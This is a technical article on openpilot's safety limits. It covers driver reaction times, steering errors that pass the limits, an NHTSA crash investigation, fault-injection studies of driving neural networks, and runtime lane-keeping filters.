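Comma's own figure gives the driver less time. According to *Safety*, maximum actuation moves the car 1 metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds under the assumed limits. A constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s² from the start would match comma's figure and bring the car to the line in 0.85 seconds. The calculation is also only a guide because openpilot controls some cars by steering torque instead of steering angle, and the same torque can turn a car more sharply on one road than on another.

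The driver has to act before the car reaches the line, because by then it is moving sideways at 2.3 m/s. If the driver's correction accelerates the car the other way at 3 m/s², it has to begin within 0.83 seconds to keep the car in the lane. Some of the distracted drivers that Becker and colleagues cite steered after 0.7 seconds, which would be barely soon enough, and only if an alert sounded the moment the error began. Others needed nearly 10 seconds, which would be far too late.

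Without any limit, a car whose tyres can hold 8 m/s² could reach the line in about 0.47 seconds. The limits roughly double the time available but don't prevent the departure. In an event sequence diagram, the next branch after the wrong command is whether the driver corrects it in time. The limits make a late correction less likely, but the likelihood also depends on how closely the driver is watching. Suppose a network makes such an error once in 1,000 hours, and drivers are too late in one case out of 20. The car then leaves its lane once in 20,000 hours. If a better network makes the error once in 10,000 hours, but drivers trust it so much that they are too late half the time, the rate is the same.

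### Errors inside the limits

The panda can't tell whether a moderate steering command suits the road. The following errors would all pass the assumed limits at 110 km/h.

| Error | Largest sideways acceleration commanded | Time to the lane edge |
|---|---|---|
| Steering as hard as allowed on a straight road | 3 m/s² | 1.05 s |
| Steering straight ahead in a bend of 500 m radius | 1.9 m/s², falling to 0 | 1.16 s |
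| Steering for a radius of 600 m in the same bend | 1.9 m/s², falling to 1.6 | 2.4 s |
| Smoothly changing into the oncoming lane over 5 seconds | 0.9 m/s² | 1.8 s |

The car that drifts in the bend belongs in the third row. It needs more steering than the network commands, so a tighter limit wouldn't help. The smooth move into the oncoming lane has a peak jerk of only about 1.1 m/s³. The panda can't distinguish it from an ordinary lane change, so any limit strict enough to block it would block ordinary lane changes too. A slow error gives the driver more time to respond, but the driver may also take longer to notice it.

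A failure to brake also stays within the limits. On 21 September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into openpilot that covers about 30,000 devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes, all into stopped vehicles, also injured 11 people. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) describes what appears to be one of them. In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two people in the Toyota's back seat.

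Investigators have not established the cause of these crashes. 汽车商业评论 notes that a powered-on device doesn't prove that openpilot was controlling the car, and that in some models the manufacturer's own cruise control does the braking. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, one of the modified versions, or forks, that other developers make. If a fork changes the safety code, comma requires it to keep and pass all of comma's safety tests. A fork could meet that requirement and still drive into a stopped car, because the safety requirements don't include stopping for one.

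The limits can also make the consequences of a late reaction worse. In 2018, comma capped openpilot's braking at 3.5 m/s². From 110 km/h, a car needs about 133 metres to stop at that rate, compared with 58 metres at 8 m/s². If openpilot first responds when a stopped vehicle is 100 metres ahead, it can't stop in time under such a cap, but the driver still could by braking harder.

### Corrupting the inputs: the 2018 study

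Researchers can study how errors spread by corrupting a value on purpose and recording what the car does, a method called fault injection. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, did this in simulation with an early version of openpilot that still had separate modules. A vision network estimated the lane and the path, radar measured the distance to the vehicle ahead, and conventional code calculated the steering, throttle and brake.

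The researchers used STPA to identify three hazards: following another vehicle too closely (H1), braking to a stop with no vehicle ahead (H2) and leaving the lane (H3). They also used the analysis to choose when to inject faults. For example, accelerating is dangerous when the car is less than two to three seconds behind a slower vehicle, so they corrupted the inputs at such moments. In 5,640 runs, 3,678 faults became active, and 1,316 of those (35.8%) led to a hazard.

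| What the researchers corrupted | Active faults | Share that led to a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Radar readings | 714 | 28.9% |
| Speed and steering sensors | 328 | 21.3% |
| Camera images (rain, fog, snow, dirt and so on) | 964 | 35.0% |
| Lane positions and path from the vision software | 540 | 99.8% |
| Distance to the vehicle ahead, vision only | 557 | 0% |
| Distance to the vehicle ahead, vision and radar | 557 | 27.3% |
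| Camera data missing | 18 | 66.7% |

Named interfaces make it possible to compare errors in different signals, as the two distance rows do. Corrupting the vision estimate alone never caused a hazard, while corrupting it together with the radar caused one in more than a quarter of cases. The cruise control evidently relied on radar, and the camera's correct estimate could not compensate for a bad radar reading. By contrast, almost every error in the path passed directly to the steering.

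The overall figure of 36% depends on the mix of faults, so it is not a hazard rate for the road. Without the 540 path faults, it would be about 25%. The camera row is even less informative about openpilot, because Comma's vision software was not public and the researchers substituted their own lane detector with ten hidden units. With that substitute, rain caused a hazard in 93% of cases and fog in none.

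Rubaiyat and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish whether timing faults by hazard analysis finds hazards more efficiently than timing them at random. They conclude that hazard analysis works better, since only 29.0% of randomly timed faults led to a hazard. But all 5,640 random faults became active, and they produced 1,634 hazards, 318 more than the guided faults produced in the same number of runs. The random faults also lasted until the end of the run, while the guided ones lasted only as long as the dangerous situation.

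In 30.5% of the hazardous runs, openpilot gave no alert. In the rest, the average time from the first alert to the hazard was between 2.7 and 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario. These averages are longer than the 1.8-second average reaction time the researchers cite, but they don't show how short the shortest warnings were. When radar or camera data disappeared, openpilot alerted the driver and stopped controlling the car instead of slowing it down.

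### Corrupting the network itself

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024) injected faults into two driving networks. Supercombo, the network openpilot used at the time, had 5.8 million weights in its convolutional layers. Learning by Cheating is a research network that drives without human supervision and outputs five waypoints.

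The researchers imitated memory errors by flipping bits in one stored weight at a time. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers store a weight as a fraction and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth. Most of the experiments flipped two bits, which error-correcting memory can detect but not repair.

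Supercombo has nearly 5.8 billion places for a two-bit fault, far too many to try. Schmedding and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by an estimate of their importance:

I = (g · w)²

Here w is the weight and g measures how much the network's error changes when w changes slightly. On a curved road in good visibility, the study then compared random faults with faults in the most important weights.

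| Corrupted weights | openpilot: hazards | openpilot: control returned to driver | openpilot: accidents | Learning by Cheating: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 2.6% | 21.4% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| From the 500 most important | 10.8% | 21.0% | 0.3% | 12% |
| From the 50 most important | 22.7% | 18.3% | 0.5% | 14% |

As the faults became more dangerous, openpilot's hazards rose almost ninefold, but it returned control to the driver slightly less often. Its checks were better at catching crude faults than harmful ones. Most handovers after random faults happened because a conventional planner could not find a feasible path from the network's output. Comma has since moved steering planning into the network, which now outputs an executable path directly. Making openpilot more end-to-end therefore removed one way to detect a bad steering plan.

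Every hazard in Learning by Cheating ended in a crash, while few of openpilot's did. Schmedding and colleagues attribute openpilot's result to the driver taking over. But they counted returning control to the driver as successful mitigation and did not measure how quickly people would respond. The two networks also differ in much more than driver supervision.

In further experiments on four example Learning by Cheating networks, faults in layers 10, 30 and 37 led to a crash in every run, and faults in layer 38, the last layer, led to a crash in 84.7% of runs. Adding Ranger, which clips internal values to the range seen in fault-free driving, eliminated crashes from the faults in layers 10 and 30, but faults in layers 37 and 38 still caused crashes in 100% and 78.4% of runs. An early fault can spread through many layers, but once Ranger has clipped it, the later layers can still produce a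 usable path. When the fault is near the output, the clipped value becomes part of the path almost directly.

In one left turn, a single flipped bit in a network weight displaced one of the five waypoints. The car fitted a curve through all five, turned too widely and hit a wall. Engineers can trace this accident from the bit to the waypoint to the wall because they injected the fault themselves and can compare the run with a fault-free one. Between the weight and the waypoint, though, they can follow only unlabeled numbers.

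These percentages also assume that a fault has already happened, so calculating a hazard rate would require knowing how often such faults occur in real cars. They don't cover cases where the car follows bright tar even though every weight is intact.

### Without a driver

Comma calls openpilot "failsafe passive", which means that it responds to a failure by ceasing to act. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system that a driver supervises. In the 500-metre bend, however, doing nothing is safe only if someone takes the wheel, because a car that steers straight ahead reaches the lane edge in 1.16 seconds, hardly later than one that swerves as hard as the limits allow on a straight road. A driverless car needs a second controller, such as the classical stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, that can keep it in the lane or bring it to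 a safe stop.

Comma also chose the limits to suit human reactions, and a driverless car might need to exceed them. Moving 1.8 metres sideways around an obstacle within the assumed limits takes about 1.4 seconds, or 42 metres at 110 km/h. With a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s² from the first instant, it would take about 0.7 seconds, or 20 metres. Loosening the limits to allow such a swerve would also let the network swerve just as hard by mistake, with nobody there to correct it.

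A check that uses the lane's position could have stopped the drift in the bend, which openpilot's limits would allow. Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such a safety filter on a track with a human driver who deliberately tried to steer out of the lane. The filter intervened just enough to keep the car in the lane, without a sudden jump in sideways acceleration or jerk. It left steering within the lane to the driver, so a similar filter could let a network drive normally.

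*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists safety assurance at runtime among the open challenges for end-to-end systems. A lane filter shows part of the difficulty because it needs the position of the lane, whereas openpilot's limits need only the command and a few readings from the car. Perceiving the lane brings back a named intermediate state that engineers can log and compare with the real road, but it also brings back perception errors. A filter that shares the network's camera may mistake the strip of tar for a lane line and hold the car to it.
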